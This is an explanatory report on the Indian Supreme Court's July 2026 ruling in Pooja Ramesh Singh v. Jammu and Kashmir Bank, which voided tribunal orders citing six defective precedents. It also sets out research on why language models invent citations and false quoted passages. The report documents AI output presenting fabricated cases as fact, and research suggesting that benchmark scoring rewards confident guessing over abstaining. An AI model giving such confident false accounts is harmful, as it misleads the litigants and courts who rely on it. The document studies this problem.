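# The Indian Supreme Court's July 2026 ruling on tribunal orders that cited AI-fabricated cases

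## The dispute, the tribunals and the terms needed to follow the case

On 2 July 2026, in *Pooja Ramesh Singh versus Jammu and Kashmir Bank Ltd*, the Supreme Court of India set aside the orders of two insolvency tribunals. The first tribunal had relied on court decisions that do not exist and on passages falsely attributed to real ones, and the second had dismissed an appeal without noticing this. Justices Pamidighantam Sri Narasimha and Alok Aradhe held that a decision resting on such material is no decision in the eyes of the law. They called it misconduct for an advocate, a lawyer enrolled to practise in Indian courts, to cite AI-generated cases without verifying them. They directed the Bar Council of India, the national body that sets advocates' professional standards, to form a committee and prescribe norms and penalties. The justices did not settle the dispute over money but sent the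 case back to the first tribunal for a fresh decision.

Hallucination usually means false output that a language model, the kind of program behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, presents as fact. The judges described it as a tendency to produce non-existent or fake results in reply to a prompt, and left the explanation of its causes to engineers. In legal work, it typically produces a fabricated citation, which refers to a case that does not exist or to a passage that a real case does not contain. A false passage attributed to a real case is harder to catch because a search will still find the case.

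### The two tribunals and the Supreme Court

Company insolvency cases in India start in the National Company Law Tribunal (NCLT), which has benches around the country. The Mumbai bench that made the first order had two members: Reeta Kohli, the judicial member, and Madhu Sinha, the technical member, who wrote the order. Technical members have experience in fields such as finance or administration.

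The losing side can appeal to the National Company Law Appellate Tribunal (NCLAT) under Section 61 of the Insolvency and Bankruptcy Code 2016. Three members, two of them judges, heard this appeal in New Delhi. A further appeal goes to the Supreme Court under Section 62. The parties also took this route in *Twinstar Technologies Limited vs Bank Of Maharashtra* (2026), a dispute over the insolvency of the Videocon group.

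### Why a precedent carries weight, and how to find one

A precedent is an earlier court decision that a judge or lawyer relies on as authority for a point of law. Article 141 of the Constitution makes the law that the Supreme Court declares binding on all courts in India, and tribunals follow it too. A tribunal that has a Supreme Court ruling on a point can therefore cite the case and state its rule instead of working the answer out from the statute. Sinha (2024), in *Jammu and Kashmir Bank Limited V/s Essel Infraprojects Limited*, repeatedly answered objections this way, citing six supposed Supreme Court rulings, each with a sentence or two in quotation marks.

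To check a precedent, a reader starts with its citation, which contains the case name and a reference to where the judgment is published. Several publishers print Indian judgments in competing series of law reports, so one case usually has several references. The best-known series is *Supreme Court Cases* (SCC), from the Eastern Book Company. Journals of India's *What is a “citation” and a neutral citation?* gives the example of Kesavananda Bharati, a landmark constitutional case. Its SCC reference is (1973) 4 SCC 225, which lists the year, volume, series and page in that order. In the *All India Reporter*, another series, the same judgment is AIR 1973 SC 1461.

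SCC OnLine is a database with its own numbering. M. Subramaniam v. S. Janaki is (2020) 16 SCC 728 in the printed volumes and 2020 SCC OnLine SC 341 in the database, where "SC" stands for the Supreme Court and 341 is a serial number.

Since July 2023 the Court has also issued its own neutral citations, which don't belong to any publisher. Each consists of the year, the letters INSC for "India Supreme Court", and a serial number, according to the notice that introduced them (Supreme Court of India, 2023). The scheme covers judgments from 2014 onward. *Pooja Ramesh Singh* is 2026 INSC 668 under this system, and 2026 SCC OnLine SC 1258 according to SCC Online's *Reliance on AI-Generated Fake Precedents Vitiates Adjudication*.

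Anyone who has seen a few citations in any of these formats can make up another that looks right, and only a search of the law reports will show whether the judgment exists.

### How a Section 7 application works

Section 7 of the Insolvency and Bankruptcy Code lets a lender ask the NCLT to start insolvency proceedings against a company in default. The lender must show a debt and a default. According to the text on India Code, the government's online collection of statutes, a financial debt is broadly money lent for interest, and it includes liability under a guarantee for such a loan. Including guarantees matters here because it allows a bank to bring insolvency proceedings against a corporate guarantor, a company that has promised to pay another company's debt if that company does not. Default means that some part of the debt has fallen due and the debtor has not paid it. The amount in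 default must be at least one crore (10 million) rupees.

The lender files evidence of the default and proposes an insolvency professional to run the company temporarily. The NCLT then has fourteen days to admit or reject the application, a limit it often misses. It admits the application if it finds that a default has occurred, the papers are complete and the proposed professional faces no disciplinary proceedings.

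The NCLT's discretion over whether to admit an application changed during the case. Under the old wording, which TaxGuru sets beside the new, the NCLT "may" admit an application that meets the conditions. In an earlier case, Vidarbha Industries, the Supreme Court had read this as leaving room for discretion. An amendment in force since 26 May 2026 replaced "may" with "shall" and barred the NCLT from rejecting such an application on any other ground. Bar and Bench's *The Insolvency and Bankruptcy Code (Amendment) Act, 2026* describes this as largely a return to an older line of authority that treated admission as mandatory. The NCLT first admitted the application in this case under the old wording, but the new wording had taken effect by the time the Supreme Court sent it back.

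Admission starts the corporate insolvency resolution process. The tribunal immediately appoints an interim resolution professional, normally the person the lender proposed, who takes over management of the company from the directors. It also declares a moratorium, which stops lawsuits against the company, prevents creditors from seizing or selling their security, and forbids the company to dispose of its assets. The process and the moratorium end when the tribunal either approves a plan to rescue or restructure the company or orders its liquidation.

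### The loan, the guarantee and the default

On 17 December 2013, Jammu and Kashmir Bank agreed to lend Rs 200 crore (2 billion rupees) to Pan India Utilities Distribution Company. Essel Infraprojects, a company in the same group, backed the loan. *NCLAT OKs order to admit Jammu & Kashmir Bk IBC plea* (Tripathi, 2025) names the media businessman Subhash Chandra as Essel's promoter (the Indian term for a founder or controlling shareholder).

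On 27 December 2013, Essel signed a guarantee of the whole loan and, in a separate document, a mortgage over 196 acres of land it owned at Gorai, in north-west Mumbai. The bank paid out the money within three days.

The group then reorganised, and the mortgaged land changed hands twice within six months of the loan. In April 2014 the Bombay High Court approved a demerger, in which Essel split off the Gorai project and transferred it to a subsidiary, Essel Urban. In June 2014 the court approved an amalgamation that merged Essel Urban into another group company, Pan India Infraprojects.

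On 18 November 2017 the bank renewed the loan at a reduced limit of Rs 130 crore. In its renewal letter, the bank asked Pan India Infraprojects, by then the owner of the land, for a fresh mortgage and a guarantee. The letter did not mention Essel's guarantee.

The borrower failed to repay. In March 2019 it acknowledged the debt and asked for more time, citing a shortage of cash, and in September the NCLT admitted it into insolvency. On 29 October 2019 the bank demanded that Essel pay about Rs 78 crore within fifteen days, but Essel did not pay. In its Section 7 application, the bank claimed Rs 87.43 crore: just under Rs 70 crore of principal, Rs 17.36 crore of interest, and about Rs 10 lakh (1 million rupees) of legal and other charges.

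The NCLT dismissed Jammu and Kashmir Bank's application on 1 March 2023 because it had admitted Essel into insolvency that day at the request of another lender, State Bank of India. The NCLAT cancelled that admission eight weeks later. The NCLT restored the application under a new number in November 2023 and admitted it on 28 August 2024. The NCLAT dismissed the appeal on 11 September 2025.

### The two arguments against the guarantee

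Nobody disputed that the bank had lent the money, that the borrower had defaulted or that Essel had signed the guarantee. The appellant, Essel director Pooja Ramesh Singh, argued on two main grounds that the guarantee no longer bound the company.

One argument was that the guarantee had moved with the Gorai land in the reorganisation, first to Essel Urban and then to Pan India Infraprojects, because the High Court had approved a transfer of liabilities along with assets. In the NCLT, Essel had added that it made no commercial sense for a company to give up the mortgaged land and keep the liability for the loan. The bank replied that the demerger had moved only the liabilities of the Gorai project. It argued that the guarantee had stayed with Essel because it covered the whole loan and could be enforced against anything Essel owned.

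The NCLAT sided with the bank, relying on clause 8 of the guarantee, under which the guarantee would survive the guarantor's absorption or amalgamation with another company. The clause does not quite cover these facts, since it does not mention demergers and the company that merged in June 2014 was Essel Urban, not Essel. The bank's argument about the scope of the demerger is the better answer.

Singh's other argument was that the bank had given up Essel's guarantee, because the renewal letter of 18 November 2017 listed the security the bank wanted and left the guarantee out. The bank pointed to a line in the letter that kept all other existing terms in force. According to Jain's (2025) summary in the NCLAT's judgment, Singh's counsel answered that this line preserved only the terms that the letter had not replaced.

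A second letter weakened the argument further. According to LiveLaw's *Corporate Debtor's Liability As Guarantor Remains Unaffected By Internal Adjustments* (2025), the NCLAT noted a request of 12 December 2017, less than four weeks after the renewal, for the bank to release Essel's guarantee. That request makes little sense if the guarantee had already lapsed, and Essel could produce no document in which the bank had agreed to the release.

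### Why admission matters to a suspended director

Admission suspends the powers of a guarantor's board over the whole business, including parts unrelated to the loan, and requires the directors to hand over the company's documents and share what they know of its affairs. They remain directors in name, hence the term "suspended director". If no rescue plan succeeds, the company goes into liquidation. An ordinary judgment for Rs 87 crore, by contrast, would leave the directors in control of the company and able to pay it, negotiate or appeal.

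Because someone else now manages the company, a director who objects to the admission appeals personally, so the case bears Singh's name rather than Essel's. The insolvency regulator's list of orders on the company, IBBI's *Essel Infraprojects Limited*, shows that Singh had won an earlier appeal, which the NCLAT decided against State Bank of India in April 2023. It also records that the Supreme Court granted a stay on 22 September 2025, eleven days after the NCLAT dismissed Singh's second appeal.

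In July 2026, the Supreme Court returned the dispute to the stage before admission without giving an opinion on either argument. It asked the NCLT to decide the application again, preferably within two weeks, and ordered both sides to leave matters as they stood in the meantime.

Two new members of the National Company Law Tribunal (NCLT) heard the case, and the tribunal took a little over seven weeks to decide it. Their order of 24 August, *Jammu And Kashmir Bank Limited Vs Essel Infraprojects Limited* (2026), rejected both arguments and admitted the application a second time. On the reorganisation, they found that nothing in the demerger scheme specifically transferred the guarantee.

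By then Essel was arguing its point about the 2017 letter under the Indian Contract Act 1872. It said that the letter had replaced the old contract with a new one, or had changed the loan's terms without the guarantor's consent, and that either would discharge the guarantor. The members answered that the letter had only asked for additional security, which clause 9 of the guarantee expressly allowed, and that Essel had shown no change in the borrower's duty to repay.

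Essel also submitted that the bank itself had argued, in the liquidation of Pan India Infraprojects, that this company had taken Essel's place under the guarantee. The members saw no contradiction, because a lender may have two guarantors and pursue both. They reappointed Hemant J. Mehta, the interim resolution professional of 2024, and Essel's directors again lost control of the company.

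## Why language models invent court cases

The six supposed rulings in the NCLT's August 2024 order looked like ordinary Indian cases. A language model can produce a case name, reference and quotation for a judgment that doesn't exist, because it writes citations the same way it writes any other text.

### How a model writes a citation

A language model writes text one token at a time, where a token is a word or piece of a word. It uses the text so far to calculate a probability for every possible next token, picks one of the more likely ones, adds it to the text and repeats the process.

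Suppose a user asks a language model for a Supreme Court ruling that a guarantor stays liable after a company reorganises. After the words "the Supreme Court held in", a case name is most likely to come next, and in a banking dispute the name often starts with a bank, followed by "v." and a company. A year in brackets, a small volume number, the letters SCC and a page number follow. Each piece is easy to predict because thousands of real citations have the same form. A quotation from the judgment is hardly more difficult to predict, since judges tend to write about guarantees in stock phrases. A model working alone does not look anything up in a law report.

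A language model can cite a famous case correctly because its training text repeats the reference so often. In a citation of Kesavananda Bharati, for example, 225 is far more likely than any other number to follow "(1973) 4 SCC". For a ruling that appears in the training text once or never, hundreds of page numbers may be about equally likely, but the model still outputs one of them, and the citation looks just as good as a correct one.

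In *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025), Kalai, Nachum and colleagues gave this contrast a mathematical form. They separate facts that follow a pattern, such as spelling, from arbitrary facts, such as birthdays. They asked DeepSeek-V3 for Kalai's birthday three times, telling it to answer only if it knew, and got three different wrong dates. Page numbers are arbitrary too, since nothing about a dispute over a guarantee implies page 225.

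Their proof compares writing true statements with the easier job of sorting true statements from false ones. Take a pile in which half the statements are true and half are random falsehoods, and use the model as the sorter: a statement passes as true if the model gives it a probability above 1/|E|, where |E| is the number of possible false statements. Then

error rate in writing ≥ 2 × error rate in sorting − |V|/|E| − δ

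where |V| is the number of true statements. With one right page and hundreds of wrong ones, |V|/|E| is tiny. The last term, δ, measures a mismatch between the model's probabilities and real frequencies. Pretraining, the first stage, in which a model learns from a huge body of text, normally keeps it small. A model that cannot tell real page numbers from false ones sorts them no better than a coin toss. Its sorting error is then near one half, and the formula puts its writing error near 100%.

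Kalai and colleagues also derive a rule of thumb for arbitrary facts. After pretraining, a model's error rate on such facts should be at least roughly the share that appear exactly once in the training text, because the number of facts seen once indicates how many the model has never seen. If 20% of birthdays appear exactly once, the model should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong.

On this account, case law looks prone to fabrication because a few landmark rulings are cited widely and many others hardly at all. *PhantomBench* (2026), a test built on concepts that do not exist, likewise treats rarity in the training data as the main predictor of fabrication, and names law among the fields at risk. The theorem also assumes that each fact can be written in only one way, whereas a single Indian judgment can have several competing references. Kalai and colleagues expect more errors when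 a fact can be written in several ways.

This does not mean language models must invent cases. The bound applies to models that have only been pretrained, and a program that answered from a fixed database and otherwise printed "I don't know" would never hallucinate.

### Why the output is a guess rather than a blank

After pretraining, developers train a model further and judge their progress by benchmarks, which are standard sets of test questions. Most benchmarks award one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or "I don't know", so a guess with a one-in-ten chance of being right earns 0.1 points on average, while answering "I don't know" earns zero. Kalai and colleagues examined ten popular benchmarks and found that nine gave no credit for abstaining and the tenth gave some.

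They propose stating a confidence threshold *t* in each question and deducting *t*/(1 − *t*) points for a wrong answer. At a threshold of 90%, a wrong answer would lose nine points, so the same one-in-ten guess would lose eight points on average. Indian engineering and medical entrance exams already penalise wrong answers similarly. The argument that scoring makes hallucination persist is plausible, but it rests on reasoning about incentives and a count of benchmarks, not on tests of models trained under different scoring rules.

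Many developers train models on people's preferences between answers, which may also encourage fabrication. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) argues that raters often prefer a confident, fluent answer to a hedged one. A model can then earn more reward for a plausible fabrication than for admitting it has no answer.

Tests on legal questions find a lot of guessing. *LegalCiteBench* (Chen, Yin and Zhou, 2026) built questions from 1,000 American judicial opinions and asked 21 models, without a search tool, to name the authorities the court had cited. The best model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, scored 6.8 out of 100. For 20 of the 21 models, more than 94% of the poor answers still named a specific case or citation.

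That test is harsh because the prompt told the models to list cases, and a real, relevant case earned no credit if the original court had not cited it. When Chen and colleagues added an instruction to express uncertainty, the models fabricated less but got no better at finding the right citation. A prompt that makes a model abstain more often still doesn't give it a page number it never learned.

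Demir (2026), in *Commit or Abstain?*, ran a cleaner, multiple-choice experiment. Each question showed a passage from an American opinion with the description of a cited case blanked out, then offered several candidate descriptions and the option "none of these". In 1,670 of the 5,314 questions, Demir had removed the right description, so "none of these" was correct. Six text-generating models still picked a description in 38% to 86% of those questions. Most were cheaper 2026 models, such as Gemini 3.8 Flash and Claude Haiku 5.5, and Demir ran them with little or no reasoning, so the largest models might do better.

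The most careful program in the experiment, Jev, returns probabilities instead of text. It still picked a wrong description in 30% of the questions that had no right answer, and its caution led it to abstain on 26% of the questions that did have one.

### Looking cases up first

The usual engineering remedy is retrieval. The software uses the user's question to search a database of judgments and places the passages it finds in the prompt, ahead of the question. The model is then much less likely to invent a case, because the most likely name for it to write is now one that the search returned.

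But the model is still predicting text, and each earlier step can fail. Some models never run the search. *NitiBench+* (Akarajaradwong, Nutanong and Chaksangchaichot, 2026) gave 33 models a search tool for Thai statutes. With the tool, 27 scored higher and six scored lower, and four of those six never used it. Searches can also miss the relevant law. In a related test of 13 open-weight models, whose developers publish them for anyone to run, the search succeeded only 48% of the time in returning the sections that the court had used. If a tool fetches five judgments and none is relevant, the model is in much the same position as one answering Demir's questions with the right answer removed.

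The errors that survive are subtler than an invented case. In *Who Checks the Citations?*, Liu, Stammbach and Henderson (2026) sorted the false citations in American court filings into five types. One is a case that does not exist. Another is a real report number that belongs to a different case. For example, 995 F.2d 348 was cited for "In re Grand Jury Subpoenas" but is the reference for Malcolm v. National Gypsum Co. The other three types cite the right case but give a wrong page, a quotation that the judgment does not contain, or a proposition that it does not support.

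Models can also make all of these errors without retrieval. LiveLaw's *Phantom Precedents* gives the Indian example of a September 2025 petition in the Delhi High Court that quoted paragraphs 73 and 74 of Raj Narain v. Indira Nehru Gandhi, a real ruling with only 27 paragraphs.

*Legal LLM Hallucination Should Be Evaluated as Failure of Legal Warrant* (2026) argues for treating the misuse of real sources as the central problem, because a real citation does not justify a claim that the source does not support. Demir cites a public tracker of 2,203 court matters involving AI hallucinations. In 933 of them, someone had cited a real authority for something it does not support.

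Models also miss some of these errors when checking finished text. In *Is this Citation on Point?*, Verma (2026) took real citations and changed either the case or only the page. Fourteen model configurations caught 93% to 100% of the wrong cases, but only 37% to 61% of the wrong pages in court opinions. They tended to accept a page because the case was on the right topic. Even at high reasoning effort, GPT-5.4 missed 40% of the wrong pages.

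### The tools of 2024

*Large Legal Fictions* (Dahl, Magesh and colleagues, 2024), a study from the time of the NCLT's order, tested general-purpose chatbots then on the market with questions about American law. According to Stanford University's AI institute, HAI, the chatbots hallucinated on 58% to 82% of legal queries.

Legal publishers were selling retrieval as the solution, and some advertised citations free of hallucination. Magesh and Surani (2024, *Hallucination-Free?*) checked those claims in a preregistered test, which means they fixed their method in advance. Products from LexisNexis and Thomson Reuters did better than GPT-4, but each hallucinated between 17% and 33% of the time.

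A small Indian study is closer to the tribunal's situation. *Evaluating the Role of Large Language Models in Legal Practice in India* (Hemrajani, 2025) tested five chatbots chosen in April 2024, including GPT-4, Claude 3 and Gemini. Each had to find at least five Indian cases relevant to a consumer complaint about an insect in a restaurant drink. A manual check found that every case they supplied was either invented or inapplicable. A lawyer with one year's experience, given the same task, supplied real, applicable cases.

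Hemrajani suggests that the models had seen little Indian case law, which fits the theory about rare facts. The study tested only one scenario and didn't count invented cases separately, so it can't show how often the models invent them. When the same chatbots wrote a judgment in the dispute, law students rated Claude 3's version above the human lawyer's. This matters for anyone reading a draft order, because the quality of the legal writing didn't reflect the quality of the research.

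### Newer models

Liu and colleagues provide the most direct measurement of how often ChatGPT's false case citations have occurred over time. They gave 92 drafting prompts to eight versions of ChatGPT, each the free default when it was current, and checked more than 8,000 citations to American cases. About 25% of the citations from the early GPT-3.5 models were false. The rate fell to 1.23% with a GPT-4o release from mid-2024, then rose to 6.57% with GPT-5.1 in late 2025. These are minimum figures because the researchers counted only non-existent cases and mismatched names, not false passages attributed to real cases.

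Newer versions put more citations in each document than GPT-3.5 did and cite less famous cases, which the theory predicts a model will get wrong. The rise therefore does not mean that GPT-5.1 is a worse model in general.

The newest results are better, but they concern statutes. In November 2026, Akarajaradwong and colleagues reported on models including Claude Fable 5.2 and Gemini 4. The best almost never invented a section of Thai law, while the rate among small open-weight models reached about 24%. The best models' low rate should not be assumed to hold for precedents. *Expert Evaluation of LLM's Open-Ended Legal Reasoning on the Japanese Bar Exam* (2026) examined answers written by models such as GPT-4o and o3, and found that 295 of 441 mentions of precedents (66.9%) were false. The rate for laws was 14.8%, perhaps because a country has a limited number of statutes and lawyers cite the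 main ones constantly.

For Indian law, the later studies measure neighbouring problems:

- Juvekar, Bhattacharya and colleagues (2025), in *Are LLMs Court-Ready?*, had three models sit the exam for advocates who file cases in the Supreme Court, without a search tool. Gemini 2.5 Pro had beaten the top human scores on multiple-choice law exams. On the paper about leading cases, however, four of five graders put it 12 to 18 points behind the best human candidate, and the fifth scored them level. Graders complained of missing and wrongly cited authorities across the models.
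- John, Singh and Panachakel (2026), in *Can Legal AI Know When It Is Wrong?*, put 60 contract-law scenarios to three chatbots in early 2026 and asked each to rate its confidence out of ten. ChatGPT, running GPT-5.2, gave a wrong verdict with a confidence of nine or more in 6.7% of scenarios, Perplexity in 15% and Meta AI in 31.7%. The prompt demanded a definite ruling, which may have raised the scores.

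Neither study counted invented citations, so the rate for a current model on Indian case law is still unknown. Any measured rate will also depend on the database used to check the citations. *Citation Grounding Measures the Oracle* (2026) checked the same text against two versions of one national registry, built ten weeks apart. The measured hallucination rate was 15% to 21% with the first version and 0.1% to 1.1% with the second. Most of the supposed fabrications were real citations missing from the first version.

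### The arithmetic of six citations

Even a low error rate adds up when an order cites several authorities. Suppose an order cites six, each citation is false with probability *p*, and the errors are independent. The probability that all six are sound is (1 − *p*)^6, so the chance that at least one is false is 1 − (1 − *p*)^6. This is about 67% at *p* = 0.17 and 6% at *p* = 0.01.

Both values are illustrative. The first matches the low end of Magesh and Surani's range, which does not measure the share of citations that are false. Liu and colleagues did count citations, and their rates for GPT-4o and GPT-5.1 give about 7% and 33%. The risk also rises with the number of citations. With twenty citations, a 1% error rate gives an 18% chance that at least one is false.

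Real errors are not independent. One model usually writes all the citations in an answer, on one subject, and if its training text contained little on that subject, every citation is more likely to be false. In the extreme case, 17% of answers would contain only false citations and the rest would contain no false ones. The chance of at least one false citation would then be 17% instead of 67%, but every citation in an affected order would be false. If errors were independent at the same rate, all six citations would be false in only about one in 41,000 orders. Because errors cluster, a reader who finds one false citation in an order has good reason to check all the others.

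## How false citations entered the tribunal's order and survived the appeal

All six Supreme Court citations in the NCLT's order of 28 August 2024 were defective. The Supreme Court of India's justices looked up each authority themselves and reported the defects in *Pooja Ramesh Singh versus Jammu and Kashmir Bank Ltd. & Anr* (2026). Three of the citations do not exist. Two belong to real cases that do not contain the quoted passages, and one attaches the wrong case name to a real report and adds an invented passage.

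| Paragraph | Authority as cited | Point it supported | What the Supreme Court found |
|---|---|---|---|
| 44 | State Bank of India v. Shree Ram Urban Infrastructure, 2020 SCC OnLine SC 341 | The 2017 renewal letter did not end the guarantee by leaving it out | Real reference, but to M. Subramaniam v. S. Janaki; invented passage |
| 45 | Everest Kento Cylinders v. Union of India, (2015) 2 SCC 1 | Asking another company for a guarantee did not cancel Essel's | Real case; invented passage |
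| 47 | ICICI Bank v. Urban Infrastructure Real Estate, (2019) 16 SCC 528 | The reorganisation did not release Essel | No such citation |
| 49 | V.S. Dempo & Co. v. Reliance Communications, (2021) 10 SCC 176 | An application can succeed without stating the date of default | No such citation |
| 51 | Canara Bank v. N.G. Subbaraya Setty, (2018) 16 SCC 228 | The bank could pursue several companies for the same debt | Real case; invented passage |
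| 53 | Sarbjit Singh v. Union Bank of India, (2022) 7 SCC 464 | A general power of attorney allowed the bank's officer to file the application | No such citation |

### What the tribunal used them for

Besides its two main arguments about the guarantee, Essel had raised three smaller objections in the NCLT. It complained that the application gave no date of default, that the officer who filed it had no authority to, and that the bank was already pursuing both the borrower and Pan India Infraprojects. Sinha rejected all three, citing one of the six authorities against each.

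The order relied on the false authorities more at some points than at others. On the renewal letter, Sinha first noted that it kept all existing terms in force, a reason that didn't depend on those authorities. On the reorganisation, she quoted the guarantee at length. But on whether the bank could pursue Essel while two other companies were in insolvency, she cited only Canara Bank v. N.G. Subbaraya Setty. The invented passage attributed to that case concerns a lender's rights over mortgaged property that has passed to another company. That would help the bank against Pan India Infraprojects, which had the land, but the question was whether the bank could pursue Essel on its guarantee.

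A false citation helped defeat Essel's objection to the officer's authority. Essel had relied on an earlier NCLAT decision, Palogix Infrastructure, to argue that the power of attorney was too general. Sinha recorded that argument but never mentioned Palogix in her findings. She thought the general wording was "likely to include" insolvency proceedings and cited Sarbjit Singh, a nonexistent case presented as a Supreme Court ruling, which would have outranked any NCLAT decision.

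Two of the invented passages also seem to conflict. One calls a corporate guarantee "an independent contract", and the other calls it "dependent on the underlying transaction". A lawyer could reconcile them, since a guarantee is a separate contract that secures another party's debt, but Sinha placed them in consecutive paragraphs without comment.

The two new members of the National Company Law Tribunal who decided the application again in August 2026 needed none of the six citations. They found the officer's authority in clauses 2(a) and 2(d) of the power of attorney, which expressly let him start proceedings to recover the bank's dues. They took the bank's demand of 29 October 2019 as the date of default because the guarantee was payable on demand. They called the rule on pursuing several companies at once well settled and cited no case for it. Most of the conclusions Sinha had supported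 with invented rulings were therefore unremarkable, and a lawyer reading her order would have had little reason to doubt them.

### A real reference under the wrong name

The reference cited in paragraph 44, 2020 SCC OnLine SC 341, belongs to a real Supreme Court judgment, so a reader who checks only whether it exists will not notice anything wrong. The judgment is M. Subramaniam v. S. Janaki, whose title names two individuals, but the citation names a bank and an infrastructure company.

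This kind of error is especially likely with an SCC OnLine reference, because almost any low serial number that a person or program invents will belong to a real judgment. An invented volume and page number, by contrast, will often point to the middle of an unrelated case.

A wrong number in a citation does not prove fabrication, because people also mistype references. For example, the NCLT's 2026 order gives the citation for one of the bank's authorities, Himachal Pradesh Financial Corporation v. Pawna Corporation, as (2015) 5 SCC 6/7, where the slash is presumably a misread digit. A reader can usually correct such an error by searching for the case name.

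The citation in paragraph 44 is wrong in more than its number, because the quoted passage is not in the judgment either. The justices gave the correct title in a footnote. They did not say whether the law reports contain a case called State Bank of India v. Shree Ram Urban Infrastructure under another reference, and they did not record either side claiming to have found one.

Everest Kento and Canara Bank are real cases, but the passages quoted from them are false. Sinha gave no page or paragraph number for any of the passages she quoted from the six cases, so a reader has to search the whole judgment to check whether a passage is in it.

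The wording alone was reason to doubt the passages, even without a database search. Five of the six describe the Supreme Court as an outsider would, in phrases such as "The Court emphasized" and "The Supreme Court held", although Sinha presented them as quotations from its judgments. Judges seldom write about their own decision that way. A careful order would not quote headnotes, the summaries that law publishers' editors write and print above a judgment, as the court's words, so even a reader who thought the passages might be headnotes had reason to question them.

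The invented passages are also cleaner than the real ones. Sinha's quotations from the guarantee are full of copying errors, such as "given of 10 be given" instead of "given or to be given". Even the Supreme Court's footnote on clause 8 has "incur" where the NCLT's later transcription has "inure". These errors are annoying but harmless, because a reader can check them against the actual guarantee.

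### Where the citations came from

The Supreme Court of India described only one piece of evidence about the source of the false citations, an affidavit from the bank. The bank stated that its counsel had not cited the judgments in argument before the tribunal and that the tribunal had obtained them through its own research.

The bank could check the first statement by asking its lawyers and looking through its own filings. It had no obvious way of observing the tribunal's research, so it seems to have inferred the second statement by elimination. The inference is reasonable, because all six authorities favour the bank, which makes Essel's counsel an unlikely source. If the bank's counsel did not supply them either, that leaves the tribunal. But the bank had an interest in attributing them to the tribunal, because the alternative was that its own lawyers had submitted fabricated cases.

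The structure of the order, like the affidavit, supports the bank's account. Sinha introduced the authorities with phrases such as "This Bench relies on" and never attributed any to counsel. Her thirteen paragraphs on the bank's case contain no precedent, but she did record Palogix among Essel's submissions, so she did not leave out every case that a party cited. This is not conclusive, because a summary of submissions can omit things.

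The justices repeated the bank's account without making a separate finding on it. They recorded no explanation from either member of the 2024 bench.

The justices checked the material and found it false, and nobody disputed the result. The claim that AI produced it is an inference. Madhavi Divan, the senior advocate who raised the problem for Singh, said the citations were "probably AI-generated". The justices opened their judgment by calling the material AI-generated, without that qualification, but they described no admission, chat record or other direct proof.

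The inference is still strong. A careless researcher might misquote a case or copy a wrong reference, but is unlikely to produce three non-existent rulings and three false passages in one order. Language models readily make all of these errors. The passages also fit the tribunal's needs suspiciously well. The one attributed to Sarbjit Singh, for instance, concerns a general power of attorney and mentions the Insolvency and Bankruptcy Code by name.

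Two of the case names contain the words "Urban Infrastructure", and the company that first received the Gorai land was Essel Urban Infrastructures. A model would be more likely to put those words in a case name if its prompt included the facts of this dispute. The overlap could also be a coincidence, since many Indian companies have similar names.

Another clue, the American spelling "honored" in one passage, is only weak evidence of chatbot use, because Sinha used American spellings elsewhere in the order and the guarantee itself contains "in favor of".

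Other passages in the order suggest that someone might have used AI for more than finding cases. Several findings use phrases such as "The Tribunal rejected" and "The Tribunal noted", as if summarising a decision already made. The account of the bank's submissions includes what looks like a ruling that Essel's arguments about the demand notice "are rejected". The findings later repeat, almost word for word, the bank's complaint that Essel's arguments were distractions from the core issue. Such text might come from a program asked to summarise the case papers, or from people cutting and pasting in a hurry.

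However the order was drafted, nobody proofread it closely. The paragraph that admits the application allows petition number 1037 of 2023, a number that appears nowhere else in the order. The same sentence orders insolvency proceedings "against" without naming the company. Both errors look like leftovers from a template. Since the missing name went unnoticed in the order's most important sentence, it is less surprising that nobody looked up six law reports.

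The justices did not identify the AI tool or the person who used it, who could have been a tribunal member, a research assistant or someone else who helped prepare the order. It is also unclear whether that person asked a chatbot directly or copied the citations from a note or website without knowing how they had been produced. In the judgment, the justices did not order an inquiry into these questions.

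### How the appellate tribunal passed the list on

The NCLAT held a preliminary hearing in the appeal on 13 September 2024, sixteen days after the NCLT's order, and gave judgment almost a year later. In paragraph 12 of that judgment, Jain listed all six authorities with their references and wrote that the NCLT had referred to them when it held that Essel's guarantee still existed.

That sentence also misdescribes the order under appeal. Sinha had cited V.S. Dempo on the date of default and Sarbjit Singh on the power of attorney, and neither point concerns whether the guarantee survived. Jain appears to have taken the case names from the order and cited them all in support of its main conclusion. Anyone comparing the list with Sinha's paragraphs would have seen the mismatch without looking up the cases.

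Paragraph 12 summarises what the NCLT had done, so it does not show that the appellate members themselves relied on the six cases. According to LiveLaw's report, they based their own reasoning on clause 8 of the guarantee and the later correspondence. Neither that report nor the news story Tripathi published on the day of the ruling mentions the precedents.

Clause 8, on the guarantor's absorption or amalgamation, was a new reason, since Sinha had not used it in her findings. Her extract from the guarantee covered the promise to repay, the bank's right to recover even if other securities failed, and payment on demand. Her order mentions clause 8 only as part of Essel's argument that the court-approved demerger had overridden it.

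The NCLAT therefore upheld the result on a ground from a real document while carrying forward a list of fabricated cases. Whether or not clause 8 could have saved the order, it helps explain why the list attracted no attention, because the members could decide the appeal without opening any of the six cases.

In appeals on the merits, each side often argues about what the documents mean, and the judges read them to see who is right. A precedent gets close attention when a party says it concerned different facts, or when the rule attributed to it sounds wrong. Nobody in a banking dispute would be surprised to read that a guarantor stays bound while the debt is unpaid.

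The Supreme Court also said that courts and tribunals implicitly trust lawyers when they cite precedents, and that verifying every citation would be a great hardship. This is true of ordinary litigation but doesn't explain these facts well, because according to the bank, no lawyer had cited these cases. The appellate members trusted another tribunal. A citation in a tribunal's order is, if anything, easier to trust than one in a lawyer's brief, because the reader assumes that somebody neutral has already read the case.

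The losing side had the best reason to check the citations, because ICICI Bank v. Urban Infrastructure Real Estate, the supposed authority on restructuring, went directly against Singh's main argument. A lawyer trying to show that the case was different would first have had to look it up, and would have found no such case at (2019) 16 SCC 528. Nothing in the published accounts of the appeal suggests that anyone looked for it.

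### How the objection reached the Supreme Court

The Supreme Court of India's first order in the appeal, *Pooja Ramesh Singh versus Jammu and Kashmir Bank Ltd & Anr* (2025), does not mention the false citations. On 22 September 2025, Justices Narasimha and Atul S. Chandurkar only asked the other side to respond and told the parties to keep things as they were. The order is short and does not list the grounds of appeal, so Singh's lawyers may already have raised the false citations in writing.

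Singh's senior counsel that day was Abhijeet Sinha, not to be confused with the tribunal member. Divan had taken over by the final hearing, where the advocate Vishesh Kalra assisted her, according to Bar and Bench's *Supreme Court declares zero tolerance to citing fake AI-generated judgments*. Kalra had also appeared for Singh in September 2025, so the legal team had not changed completely. It is not publicly known who first looked up the citations, or when.

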